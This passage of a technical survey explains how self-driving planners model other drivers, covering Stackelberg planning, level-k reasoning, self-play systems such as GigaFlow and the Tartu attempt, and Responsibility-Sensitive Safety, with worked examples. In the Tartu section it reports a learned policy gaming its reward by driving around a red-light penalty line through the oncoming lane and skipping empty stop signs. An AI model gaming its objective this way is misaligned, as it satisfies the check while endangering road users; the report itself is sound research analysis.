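Recordings of human driving can mislead a planner about how other drivers will respond to it. Suppose half of the drivers on the main road yield, and human drivers on the slip road pull out only when they can see the other car slowing. Every driver in the recordings who faced a merging car will then have yielded. A model that learns the probability of yielding given a merge would estimate it at 100 per cent, and a planner that relied on this estimate would also pull out in front of the half who don't yield. Simulating the encounter step by step helps, because the simulated driver responds to the positions and speeds at each moment rather than to the fact that a merge took place. But simulation can't supply the missing examples of what people do when someone pulls out without waiting for them to slow.

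### A leader and a follower

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, attribute more to the other driver, namely a reward of their own and the ability to pursue it. Write e for the ego vehicle's planned actions, h for the human's, and x for the present situation. The human picks the best response to the plan, and the ego vehicle picks the plan whose response suits it best:

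h\*(e) = arg max over h of R_human(x, e, h)

e\* = arg max over e of R_ego(x, e, h\*(e))

This is a Stackelberg game with the ego vehicle as leader. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, gives three reasons for not solving the full game, in which each side also tries to influence the other. The computation is prohibitive, people don't solve games in everyday driving, and a game may have several equilibria with no way to tell which one will occur. The simpler Stackelberg version assumes that the human can guess the ego vehicle's next few moves, which is plausible only if the planner looks a short way ahead. The ego vehicle therefore carries out only the first step of its plan and then plans again.

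To improve a plan, the computer has to work out how the human's best response would shift if the plan changed slightly. Sadigh obtains this from the fact that the slope of the human's reward is zero at the best response, which gives

dh\*/de = −(∂²R_human/∂h²)⁻¹ · ∂²R_human/∂h∂e

For example, let e and h be the speeds of the ego vehicle and of a driver behind it, and let the driver's reward be −(h − 15)² − (h − e)². The driver wants to travel at 15 m/s but also to match the ego vehicle's speed. The second derivative with respect to h is −4 and the mixed derivative is 2, so the formula gives one half, meaning that the driver slows by 0.5 m/s if the ego vehicle slows by 1 m/s. At an ego speed of 5 m/s, the driver settles at 10 m/s.

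The planner needs the human's reward. Sadigh and colleagues estimated it beforehand by inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations in a driving simulator, and used the same reward for every driver. To test whether the planner could influence people, they had ten licensed drivers use a steering wheel and pedals to drive a car in a simple simulator seen from above. In some runs the automated car's reward covered only its own speed and safety; in others it also included an effect on the human. With that addition, and without being programmed with specific manoeuvres, the car merged in front of drivers to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that they would go first. All three effects were statistically clear, though the drivers did not follow the model's predictions exactly.

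The study showed that a car can change what people do, at least when they risk nothing by braking late. It did not test whether merging this way is safer than waiting, or whether drivers would accept it on real roads.

### Drivers who don't respond

In the merge example, a leader earns 1 point every time, as long as every through driver sees it commit and follows the payoffs. But suppose 2 per cent of drivers do not see the merging car or do not care. Going is then worth

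0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−100) = −1.02

The car should wait, because waiting is worth zero and proceeding has a negative expected value, even though 49 drivers in 50 yield as the model predicts. A planner that always assumes the most likely response leaves out the one driver in 50 who doesn't yield, so it will never find that waiting is better.

Treating the automated car as the leader is also an assumption. A through driver who holds speed early enough also makes a commitment, and the best response is to wait. If two automated cars both plan as leaders, each car's plan relies on the other giving way, and they reach the outcome in the table where both lose 100 points.

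One reply is to keep checking whether the driver is responding. Trautman points out that the cooperative model initially predicts that people will make room, but as the robot gets closer to someone who isn't doing so, the evidence outweighs that prediction and the robot goes around them, as happened in the cafeteria.

In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) also let the car act in order to learn about another driver. They treat that driver's reward, including driving style and attentiveness, as the hidden state, and the car chooses actions to reveal it. For example, the car might inch forward at an intersection to see whether the other driver lets it through. This method estimated drivers' hidden traits significantly better than watching passively.

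A rough calculation shows how much such a test could help at the merge. Suppose the merging car edges towards the line, and that nine in ten of the drivers who would respond slow down visibly, while one in ten of the others happens to slow for some other reason. In 1,000 merges, 980 drivers would respond and 20 would not, so 882 of the first group and 2 of the second slow down. If the merging car goes only in those cases, it gains 882 points and loses 200, for a net gain of 0.68 points per merge instead of a loss of 1.02. However, it waits unnecessarily for 98 drivers who would have yielded, and it still causes two crashes in every 1,000 merges.

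The calculation assumes that the car can edge forward safely and still go back. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, consider it almost impossible to infer a driver's traits during a short encounter, such as when two cars meet at an intersection. They are probably right about traits, but the merging car only needs to detect whether this driver is slowing down now. That is easier to observe, although the driver could look away and stop slowing a second later.

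An error in the estimated reward is harder to notice in advance. In the earlier illustration, suppose the driver behind cares three times as much about keeping to 15 m/s as the planner believes. The real reward is −3(h − 15)² − (h − e)², and when the ego vehicle slows to 5 m/s, the driver settles at 12.5 m/s instead of 10 m/s. The driver slows down, as the planner expected, but closes in at 7.5 m/s instead of 5 m/s. Replanning every fraction of a second will correct this if the gap is long enough. Sadigh accepts that using the method on real roads would require more emphasis on safety, a longer planning horizon and a model that allows for differences between drivers.

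### Levels of reasoning

Behavioural economists have found that people in unfamiliar games rarely reason all the way to an equilibrium. In level-k models, a level-0 player acts at random or by a simple rule, and a player at each higher level plays the best response to the level below. Bouton and colleagues cite evidence that two or three levels describe human behaviour better than a Nash equilibrium does.

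At each level, finding the best response is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem because the other drivers' policies are already fixed. The planner needs a model of how level-0 drivers behave and an estimate of which levels of driver it is likely to meet, but it doesn't need each driver's private reward.

The simple version fails at the merge. If level-0 drivers choose at random, a level-1 merging car waits and a level-1 through car yields. At level 2, the merging car goes because it expects the through car to yield, and the through car keeps going because it expects the merging car to wait, so they crash. At level 3 both become cautious again, and the pattern repeats with each further pair of levels.

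Bouton and colleagues train each new policy among a mixture of drivers from all the lower levels, so that it doesn't learn a best response to just one level. In the merge table, mixing every lower level in equal shares would keep both cars cautious up to level 50, because even a small share of random drivers makes bold driving too risky. The mixture therefore prevents the oscillation, but how boldly the resulting policy drives depends on how many unpredictable drivers the designers include.

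Their own task was to get past a broken-down car by changing lanes in slow, dense traffic. Level-0 drivers followed an extended IDM that made them yield with probability c, which varied between 0 and 1 across drivers, and changed lanes by a hand-written rule. Policies at levels 1, 3 and 5 learned to change lanes, while those at levels 2 and 4 learned to stay in the lane the others wanted to enter. Every half second, a policy chose one of three target speeds and whether to change lanes. The reward was 1 for passing the broken-down car and -1 for a collision, plus much smaller terms for speed and lane. Each level took about an hour to train on one processor.

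Bouton and colleagues then tested every policy in 500 simulations for each kind of traffic, with 50 other cars on the road. All three lane-changing policies succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The level 1 policy, which amounts to standard reinforcement learning against rule-based cars, performed worse among higher-level drivers than the level 3 and level 5 policies, even though level 3's training had not included some of those drivers. Level 5 performed little better than level 3. These results support training among drivers with varied responses, though the same procedure produced the varied drivers used in both training and testing.

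Every learned policy collided in more than 2 per cent of runs. Under the payoffs in the merge table, that collision rate would give an average score below −1.02 points per attempt, which is worse than never moving. The reward probably contributed to the collisions. If the penalty for a crash is only as large as the reward for a success, then, ignoring the smaller terms, an attempt is worthwhile whenever it succeeds more than half the time. The policies also had no minimum gap for changing lanes, because large gaps were so rare that requiring one would have made the task impossible.

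### Equilibrium and selfishness

Equilibrium planning searches for a Nash equilibrium among the trajectories of all the drivers, without assuming a fixed order of leader and follower or a fixed number of reasoning steps. The method requires knowing what every driver wants, including how much each cares about the others.

Psychologists call this last quantity social value orientation and express it as an angle, φ. Valiente and colleagues write a vehicle's total reward as

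R = cos φ · r_own + sin φ · r_others

A driver whose angle φ is 0 degrees is purely selfish, and one at 90 degrees is purely altruistic. Suppose a driver can either safely close a gap and gain 1 point, or leave it open so that someone else gains 1 point. The driver leaves it open if φ is above 45 degrees. A planner can estimate φ from a few such choices and use it to predict the next one.

Knowing the angles does not determine who goes first. For any two drivers with angles strictly between 0 and 90 degrees, "go and yield" and "wait and hold" are both equilibria. Even a selfish through driver yields to avoid a crash if the merging car goes, and even a generous one gains a little by holding speed if it waits. A through driver with an angle above 45 degrees would prefer "go and yield", but the merging driver may not know that. Sadigh's objection about multiple equilibria still applies, and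 the planner needs a signal, a local custom or a first move to choose between them.

Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers*, doubt that planners can maintain such models of people, because fatigue, distraction and stress change how a person drives over time, and tracking beliefs about each person scales badly to many drivers. They instead give each automated car a reward that includes the welfare of nearby human drivers and other automated cars, with a separate weight for each group. In a motorway merge, for example, one automated car may slow the traffic behind it while two others speed up, opening a gap. Toghi and colleagues report that this improved safety and traffic flow compared with selfish automated cars, but that too much altruism made traffic flow worse.

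### More cars, more computation

The computation needed to model responses grows quickly with the number of cars. With six possible actions per car, as in the lane-changing task, the ego vehicle and one neighbour have 36 joint actions at each step, and with eight neighbours there are about 10 million. The 2019 merging paper describes game-theoretic planning as generally too slow for use on the road with more than two participants. Sadigh's method avoids listing the combinations by using gradients to improve one continuous plan, and it runs close to real time with one human driver. With several, it must also model how the drivers respond to one another, which brings back the game that the method was meant to avoid.

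Planners usually save computation by reasoning less. Trautman and colleagues had their robot consider only the five people most likely to collide with it. In Konstantinidis and colleagues' simulation, each driver reacts to the latest positions without reasoning about what the others are thinking, so each extra car adds one driver to simulate instead of multiplying the number of futures to consider.

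With reinforcement learning, most of the computation needed to account for other drivers' responses happens during training. The lane-changing policies take information about the eight nearest cars and choose an action with a single pass through a network, no matter how many hours it took to learn which drivers give way. But the model of other drivers is spread through the network's weights, which makes it harder to adjust. If drivers in a new city yield less often, an engineer can change a number in an explicit planner, but would have to retrain the policy or give it some way of recognizing the difference.

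Toghi and colleagues have the automated car learn from experience so that it can drive without an explicit model of human drivers. That experience comes from a simulator, though, so the designers still have to decide how the simulated humans respond when a car pulls out in front of them.

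## Treating other road users as learners: self-play

In self-play, copies of the policy drive the other vehicles too, and all of them learn, so engineers do not decide in advance how other drivers will respond when a car pulls out. At the start of training, every driver acts at random and soon crashes. The other vehicles drive better as the policy improves.

Engineers still have to write a reward, but listing what drivers want (to arrive, to avoid a crash, to stay on the road) is easier than describing how they behave. A driver's response to being cut off then follows from that driver's own reward, as it does in Sadigh's planner. Unlike that planner, self-play does not require estimating the reward from human demonstrations or computing the driver's best response while the car is moving.

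The traffic also gets harder at about the rate the policy can handle, which *TerraZero* calls an automatic curriculum. A policy that has just learned to stay in its lane drives among others at the same skill level. Later, the other drivers close gaps and reach junctions at speed, so the policy has to learn timing.

Self-play produces rare conflicts without anyone scripting them. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* that the mix of behaviour keeps shifting as the agents learn, and that it produces many dangerous encounters that human recordings hardly ever contain. Each encounter also yields more experience, because every car involved in a near miss learns from it, whereas in log replay only the ego vehicle does.

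One reason to doubt self-play as a method for driving is that, as Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) note in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, most of its successes have come in variants of zero-sum games such as chess and Go, while drivers have partly shared interests. A chess program playing an equilibrium strategy does no worse if its opponent plays differently, but two skilled drivers with different conventions can still collide.

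### How GigaFlow trains

Most later self-play projects for driving borrow from GigaFlow, a simulator and training system. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025) used it to train one policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving without any recordings of human driving.

GigaFlow runs 38,400 worlds in parallel on eight graphics processors. Each world uses one of 128 map variants, which the team made by stretching, skewing and mirroring eight synthetic maps from the CARLA simulator. GigaFlow places between one and 150 road users at random positions and gives each a destination and up to three waypoints. Their routes cross constantly because the maps are small and the destinations are random.

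Every 0.3 seconds, each agent observes the nearby lanes, road edges and traffic lights, together with the position, heading, speed and size of up to 20 other road users within 200 m. It can't observe their accelerations or destinations. The network then chooses one of 12 combinations of changes in forward and sideways acceleration. It has no memory of earlier steps, so it can't recognize an aggressive driver from what the driver did ten seconds ago.

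In GigaFlow, the same network controls cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. They differ in length, from 0.8 m to 7 m, and in how strongly they accelerate and steer, but all move according to the same model of a steered vehicle. A pedestrian therefore moves, in effect, like a very small car. *SHRED* (2026) identifies this as a limitation and instead trains vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians together with separate rules of motion, rewards and goals.

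Sharing a network changes how drivers reach a convention. In the merge example, one network now controls both the merging car and the through car. It can distinguish the two roles by the cars' positions on the road, and every update can change its behavior in both. If it learns that the through car goes first, every driver in every world then follows that convention.

### Drivers with different rewards

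GigaFlow gives its simulated drivers different reward weights, because a population of identical drivers would be easy to predict. At the start of each drive, every agent draws its own weights for collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, reversing and red lights. The network takes these weights as an input, which is called reward conditioning. The same network can therefore drive cautiously or recklessly depending on the weights, and engineers can choose a driving style after training by setting them.

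Reaching a waypoint earns 1. For an agent moving at v metres per second, a collision earns

−(α + 0.1·v), with α drawn evenly between 0 and 3

Suppose a merging car earns a waypoint worth 1 if it goes and the through car yields, earns nothing if it waits, and crashes at 5 m/s if it goes and the through car doesn't yield. A driver with α = 0 loses 0.5 in a crash, so it should go if the chance that the through car yields is above about 33 per cent. A driver with α = 3, which may appear on the same slip road, loses 3.5 and should go only if that chance is above about 78 per cent.

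Agents can't observe each other's weights, so the through car's policy has to work whether the merging driver has an α of 0 or 3. It can't rely on one fixed convention as fully as it could if all drivers were identical. A few agents have such a low weight on lane direction that they drive against the traffic.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also added faults by hand. Up to 5 per cent of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at arbitrary moments. Training excludes these agents' experience, so the network learns to drive among them without learning their faults.

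These additions qualify the claim that nobody has to model other drivers. The simulated drivers learn how to negotiate a merge, but the engineers chose how many drivers are inattentive and how much a crash counts against the most reckless one. They also capped red lights at ten seconds. Delayed rewards count for less, so a long enough wait would make running the light worthwhile.

### Learning from the unusual moments

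GigaFlow trains the shared network by independent learning with PPO, so the guarantees for single-agent methods do not apply. PPO relies on the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action turned out than expected. A second network, the critic, provides the expectation by predicting future reward. Most driving goes as expected. When a car follows a straight, clear road, for example, the advantage is close to zero and the experience barely changes the policy.

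Cusumano-Towner and colleagues use advantage filtering, which drops every sample whose advantage, positive or negative, is less than 1 per cent of the size of the largest recent ones. This removes about 80 per cent of the data and raises the training speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps per second. In a smaller experiment with about 30 per cent of the full computation, training without the filter also produced a worse driver, which levelled off at a lower score on one CARLA test and missed up to 5 per cent of its goals.

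At full speed, the system simulates 42 years of driving per hour. The complete run covered about 9,500 years in under ten days. At the reported cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, the 1.6 billion km would cost under $8,000.

Some skills appeared late in training. In one diagnostic scene, an obstruction closes all but one lane of a motorway, so every car has to merge. Cars from the far lane sometimes got through after about 3 million km of training, and all of them reliably did after 90 million km. The cars needed the full 1.6 billion km to learn to merge three streams of traffic into one without traffic lights.

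### What 17.5 years between incidents means

In its longest test, the GigaFlow policy averaged 17.5 simulated years, or about 3 million km, between incidents, which included any collision or departure from the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers, and one crash of any kind per 24,800 km for ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco.

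The test conditions were much easier than those on a city street. Every driver was a copy of the same policy, and the researchers gave all of them the cautious weights, including the highest collision penalty. They removed the random disturbances to the controls, used ordinary traffic-light timings and had the cars decide 15 times a second. Each car also perceived vehicles as 10 cm larger on each side than they were.

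The result shows that about 50 careful copies of the policy can share a road network for a very long time. This is useful for simulating traffic, and it rules out many of the small errors that usually accumulate in long simulations. It does not estimate how often the policy would crash among people, since a policy trained with its own copies may depend on how those copies drive.

### Tests among other drivers

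Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the same trained GigaFlow network, without fine-tuning, on three established benchmarks with traffic it had not trained in. Scores are out of 100.

| Test | GigaFlow | Strongest rival in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan Val14, reactive traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 |
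| Waymax | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

In CARLA, GigaFlow was compared with a hand-written expert driver. Both have access to the exact positions of all road users. Waymax simulates short scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded American traffic. In this test, a variant of IDM moved the other cars along their recorded paths. Waymax has no overall score, so the researchers combined progress, collisions and road departures into one.

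GigaFlow trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, so the CARLA roads were not entirely new to it. The nuPlan and Waymax roads were new, so the results there are better evidence that the policy can drive in unfamiliar places. But rule-based cars supplied the moving traffic in all three benchmarks. People appear in these tests mainly through recorded starting positions and, in Waymax, recorded paths.

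Another Waymo test measures how closely simulated road users resemble recorded ones. GigaFlow scored 0.62, ahead of several models trained on the recordings. Replayed human driving scored 0.72, and a policy that never moves scored 0.50. GigaFlow did well on avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It did much worse on matching human speeds, where it scored 0.26 and the replayed drivers scored 0.56.

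### Who was at fault

GigaFlow had 187 collisions in the 44,097 Waymax scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each one and judged that only five were both the policy's fault and avoidable. They attributed 104 (55.6 per cent) to the simulator's cars, for example when one swerved into the ego vehicle. In another 78 (41.7 per cent), the scene began with a collision already under way.

The collision rate is about one in 236 scenes, or about one in 8,800 if only the five collisions blamed on the policy are counted. The researchers who trained the policy assigned the fault themselves, although they published videos of the failures. The policy is clearly not at fault in scenes that begin with a collision, but the 104 crashes with badly behaved cars are more debatable, because avoiding other people's mistakes is part of safe driving.

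In nuPlan, the researchers found that the policy was not at fault in any of its 15 collisions in 1,118 drives. They attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to replayed pedestrians who walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving, and two to other vehicles that ignored traffic lights. Under the benchmark's stricter automatic rules, the policy scored 98.4 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions.

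### Self-play in recorded scenes

Cornelisse and colleagues took a simpler approach and trained on real road layouts to produce dependable simulated drivers for testing automated cars. Each scene from the Waymo dataset supplies a map and every vehicle's recorded starting point and endpoint. The simulator discards the movements in between, and one shared policy drives up to 64 vehicles at once. Each vehicle has nine seconds to come within 2 m of its endpoint.

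The reward is 1 for arriving and −0.75 each for colliding and leaving the road. All the drivers share one network, which has only about 50,000 parameters, compared with 6 million in GigaFlow. Each driver can see 50 m and has no memory. Training with PPO took a day on one graphics processor.

In 10,000 scenes that the policy had not trained on, 99.81 per cent of vehicles reached their goals, 0.44 per cent collided and 0.31 per cent left the road. These averages include vehicles that started next to their goals and only had to stay put. Without them, the figures are 99.4, 0.5 and 0.6 per cent. A collision rate of 0.5 per cent is one collision per 200 nine-second drives, or one every 30 minutes of driving. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that this is far worse than human driving. About 9 per cent of the scenes contained at least one failure.

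Training on more varied scenes helped the policy generalize. The researchers trained on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 scenes, and with 10,000 or more, the policy did about as well in new scenes as in those it had trained on. Rare layouts, especially roundabouts, remained difficult, and collisions were concentrated where drivers had to let one another pass.

Self-play did not prepare the policy for a task that the scenes almost never contained. When the researchers placed goals behind the vehicles in 13 test scenes, the share of vehicles that reached their goals fell from 100 to 53.5 per cent. Fifteen minutes of extra training brought it back to 100 per cent. Because this training used the same 13 scenes, the result shows how quickly the policy adapts but not how well it would turn round in other scenes.

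The recorded scenes limit what the policy can learn. They contain no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights in this version, and a driver disappears when it reaches its goal. The scenes last nine seconds, so long queues and slow negotiations have little time to develop.

### The Tartu attempt

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (August 2026), Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen of the University of Tartu describe their attempt to build a system like GigaFlow for a car they hope to run in Tartu, Estonia. They trained two networks using PPO, random reward weights and a detailed map of the city. One is a Transformer, which relates all the observed objects to one another, and the other is a simpler network with a memory.

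On the CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 routes, the Transformer scored 29 and the simpler network 30, compared with 93 for GigaFlow. The score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with each infraction. The Transformer completed 84 per cent of each route on average, but its infractions greatly reduced its score.

Few of those infractions were crashes with other road users. The Transformer's rate of collisions with vehicles on these routes was 0.02, lower than GigaFlow's 0.07. But the Transformer's rate of red-light violations was 2.20, compared with 0.01 for GigaFlow, and its rate of stop-sign violations was 0.73, compared with zero.

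The training simulator marks a red light with a line across the lane that enters the junction, and penalizes a car for crossing it. The policy sometimes avoided the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues found this in about 16 per cent of the 110 violations they watched. Most of the others occurred because CARLA, unlike the training simulator, counts a violation if the light turns red before the car is fully in the junction, even if the car has already crossed the line.

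The policy stopped at stop signs mainly when another car was approaching. In 62 per cent of 117 violations, there was nobody it needed to yield to. In 24 per cent it yielded, but before or after the line, and in 14 per cent it drove on and created a dangerous situation. This behaviour follows from the reward. Most of the lines on the Tartu map are yield lines, so the researchers treated all of them that way and gave no penalty for crossing one. Stopping on an empty road therefore delayed the car without increasing its reward.

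Sisask and colleagues tested the policy on the Tartu map in 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. The cars would have collided if neither had changed speed. None collided, but the car on the main road yielded in 59 per cent of encounters, which a human driver in that position would not expect to do. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, the order in which the cars went changed in only one encounter. The copies of the policy had learned a convention for who goes first that had almost nothing to do with the stop line.

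The policy was similarly uneven in how it treated pedestrians. It stopped for 39 per cent of those waiting at a crossing, and when a pedestrian was already walking, it drove across in front of them 15 per cent of the time.

### Why the scores differ so much

The two projects differ in too many ways for the scores to isolate a cause.

| | GigaFlow | Tartu |
|---|---|---|
| Training roads | 128 variants of eight CARLA maps | Tartu, 436 km of lanes |
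| Network parameters | About 6 million | About 600,000 |
| Simulated experience | 9,500 years | 57 years (Transformer), 630 years (simpler network) |
| Longest training drive | 6 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Learning agents per world | Up to 150 | Up to 32 |

The maps probably explain part of the CARLA gap. The Tartu policies sometimes stopped halfway round a tight turn even though they had room to continue, and Sisask and colleagues suspect that the policies' training had not included such turns. But neither project trained on the Waymax roads, and the Transformer still collided in 2.2 per cent of those scenes, compared with 0.43 per cent for GigaFlow.

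Experience is also a plausible cause, because some skills developed late in GigaFlow's training. GigaFlow simulates the Transformer's 57 years of experience in about 80 minutes. But more experience did not guarantee better driving. The simpler network had eleven times as much as the Transformer and collided about twice as often in Waymax. The length of the drives may also matter. A policy trained on drives of at most 40 seconds in a small area gets little practice at finding its way back after a blocked turn, and the Tartu policies left the planned route in 45 per cent of CARLA scenarios.

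Model size is a less certain explanation. Sisask and colleagues tried larger networks in preliminary experiments and found little difference, but a larger network might need more training before it helps.

The reward explains the results at stop signs more directly than any of these. The comparison is still incomplete, because the GigaFlow paper lists a penalty for running stop signs in one place, but its detailed formula penalises only crossing a stop line on red. The results at red lights are harder to explain. As far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, GigaFlow modelled red lights in much the same way as they did, yet its policy hardly ever ran one in CARLA.

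The Tartu results weaken the idea that good driving emerges from self-play alone. The agents did learn to avoid collisions, because every agent loses by crashing. Signs and lanes influenced the policy only where the reward, or the other drivers, made them matter. Sisask and colleagues propose longer training, more precise rewards and some use of human driving data.

### From simulator state to camera images

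All these policies receive a list of exact positions and speeds, which no real car has. A policy that drives from cameras must extract the same information from images, and rendering realistic images is too slow for billions of training steps. Several projects in 2026 looked for ways to avoid this problem.

Rowe and colleagues first train a teacher by self-play on exact positions. Then they train a camera policy, the student, in a simulator that draws vehicles as plain boxes. The student drives every car, and at each step the teacher provides the action it would have taken. Finally, they retrain only the part of the student that interprets images, using pairs of real photographs and box drawings of the same scene. On HUGSIM, a benchmark with realistic images reconstructed from recorded drives, the student scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained to copy human driving.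 It did worse on the hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause a crash. In those scenes, it tended to yield and get stuck, while the imitation policy often outran the attacking cars.

A policy can learn bad habits from a teacher that knows where hidden cars are. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by running self-play directly on simple drawn images from four cameras on each car. After about 35 million km of training, its policy ran red lights on the training maps about six times as often as a policy with exact information, perhaps because a distant light covers only a few pixels. In unfamiliar layouts from the Waymo dataset, it reached 86 per cent of its goals, compared with 72 per cent for the policy with exact information.

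At blind corners, the camera policy slowed down whether or not a car was hidden behind the building. The policy with exact information sped up when the road beyond was empty, which it could detect only from the simulator's data.

In *ARGUS*, a later system from the same group, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) train a policy on drawn images for 5 million hours of driving, mostly by self-play. Towards the end they mix in scenes where the other vehicles follow recordings, on the grounds that "self-play traffic is not human traffic". They then keep the driving part of the network fixed and train a new image encoder on 25 hours of reconstructed camera views. On one benchmark, 2.2 hours of these views were enough for the policy to beat the best imitation planner, which had trained on 1,800 hours of driving. These tests also took place in simulators, with images rebuilt from recorded drives.

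## Treating other road users as unpredictable: hard safety rules and adversarial training

A policy adapts to the traffic it trains in and may crash among drivers who behave differently. Engineers can make simulated drivers more realistic, or they can try to build a car whose safety doesn't depend on predicting other road users correctly.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that better simulation can't establish that a driving policy is safe. Suppose a simulator reproduces the real accident rate of one policy almost exactly. Engineers then change the policy, and the new version very rarely does something odd that confuses human drivers. The old policy never did this, so the earlier validation didn't test how people would react to it. Road testing is no easier, because showing that a car causes less than one death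 per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

### Learning without assumptions about the traffic

In their 2016 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used the policy gradient to avoid the Markov assumption, because they doubted that partially observable MDPs or Markov games would lead to practical algorithms for driving. Let s̄ be a whole trip, with situations s₁ to s_T and actions a₁ to a_T, and let R(s̄) be its total reward. A network with weights θ chooses action a in situation s with probability π_θ(a | s). By their Theorem 1,

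∇ E[R(s̄)] = E[ R(s̄) · Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

The left side is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the expected reward. The right side is an average the computer can estimate from simulated trips. Changing the weights in the estimated direction makes the actions in each trip more or less likely, depending on how the trip turned out.

The proof starts from the probability of a trip, which is a product of two factors for each step:

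P(s_t | everything before) · π_θ(a_t | s_t)

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The first factor, which describes the road and the other drivers, does not contain θ, so its derivative is zero and only the policy's terms remain. This step fails in self-play, where copies of the policy drive the other cars, because the first factor then contains θ too.

### The price of a rare accident

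The theorem makes the estimate correct on average, but individual estimates can be far off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that rare accidents make this problem severe. Suppose a trip that ends in an accident returns −r and any other trip returns between −1 and 1. If accidents have probability p, they lower the expected reward by pr. When pr is much smaller than 1, a reckless policy can make up the loss by completing a few more overtakes, so r has to be larger than 1/p. But the variance of the return is at least

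pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

and for such large penalties this is roughly pr², which is more than 1/p.

If p is one in a million, r must be at least a million. When r is a million, the variance of the return is also about a million and the standard deviation is about 1,000, even though the returns of accident-free trips differ by no more than 2 points. Estimating the average return with a standard error of 0.1 would take 100 million trips, about 100 of which would contain an accident. Estimating the gradient is harder, and the algorithm needs a new estimate each time the weights change.

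Simulation has become far cheaper since 2016. GigaFlow's 1.6 billion km equals about 4 billion trips of 400 m, the length of the merging task in the 2016 paper. That is enough for 40 such estimates at 100 million trips each, but training takes many more than 40 updates. The 2016 paper's example is an accident probability of one in a billion, which would require 100 billion trips for a single estimate.

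However, GigaFlow's drivers lost only a few points for a crash and still averaged about 3 million km between incidents when driving among copies of themselves, so modest penalties can produce a low accident rate, at least in cooperative traffic. In practice, the variance argument rules out choosing a very low accident rate in advance and enforcing it through the penalty alone.

### A learned manoeuvre within fixed constraints

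Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore enforce safety outside the learning process. The learned part of their system produces what they call Desires: a target speed, a position across the road in half-lane steps, and a label for each other vehicle indicating whether the car should give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of it.

A planner that does not learn turns the Desires into a path for the next second, looking for the lowest-cost sequence of ten points a tenth of a second apart. For a vehicle labelled "give way", for example, the cost is zero if the ego vehicle reaches the crossing point at least half a second later, and it rises as that margin shrinks. Fixed constraints exclude any path that leaves the road or comes close to another vehicle's predicted position at nearly the same moment. These constraints prevent the planner from carrying out an unsafe manoeuvre even if the learned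 part selects one.

The 2016 design takes the accident penalty out of the learning problem, but its safety still depends on a model of other drivers. If a van is predicted to go straight on but swerves, a path can satisfy every constraint and still end in a crash. One second is also a short horizon, because a car travelling at 16 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² takes 2.7 seconds to stop. A path that is clear for one second may therefore lead to a crash that the car can no longer avoid.

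The researchers demonstrated the system on a double merge, where cars arrive from both sides and many have to cross to the other side within 100 m. At ten decisions a second, the approach and merge take about 250 steps, and this length also makes the gradient noisy. They therefore split the decision into a sequence of smaller ones, such as whether to change lanes and then whether to go, stay or push. Some of these could be learned from episodes of only 20 to 30 steps. The networks first imitated human drivers and then trained in a simulator, where half the agents stayed fixed and the other half learned. The halves swapped roles for ten rounds.

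Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published their results as a set of videos. They used proprietary software and data, and they call the work "a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment". The videos show that a system built this way can learn to negotiate a hard merge in simulation. They don't establish that the constraints prevent accidents or that the split works better than learning everything together, because there is no collision rate and no comparison with another method.

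### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The 2017 paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues sets limits on what other drivers may do instead of forecasting what they will do. They argue that absolute safety is impossible, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop the cars around it from hitting it, and avoiding that risk would mean "staying in the parking lot". Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident and can compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes. It expresses five rules mathematically: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, give right of way rather than take it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

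For the first rule, a car travelling at speed v_r behind one travelling at v_f needs a gap of at least

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if this is negative. Here ρ is the follower's response time, a the most it may accelerate during that time, b the least it will brake afterwards, and B the most the front car will brake.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The follower may cover 7.75 m before it responds and another 32 m while braking. The front car needs 14.1 m to stop, so the safe gap is 25.7 m.

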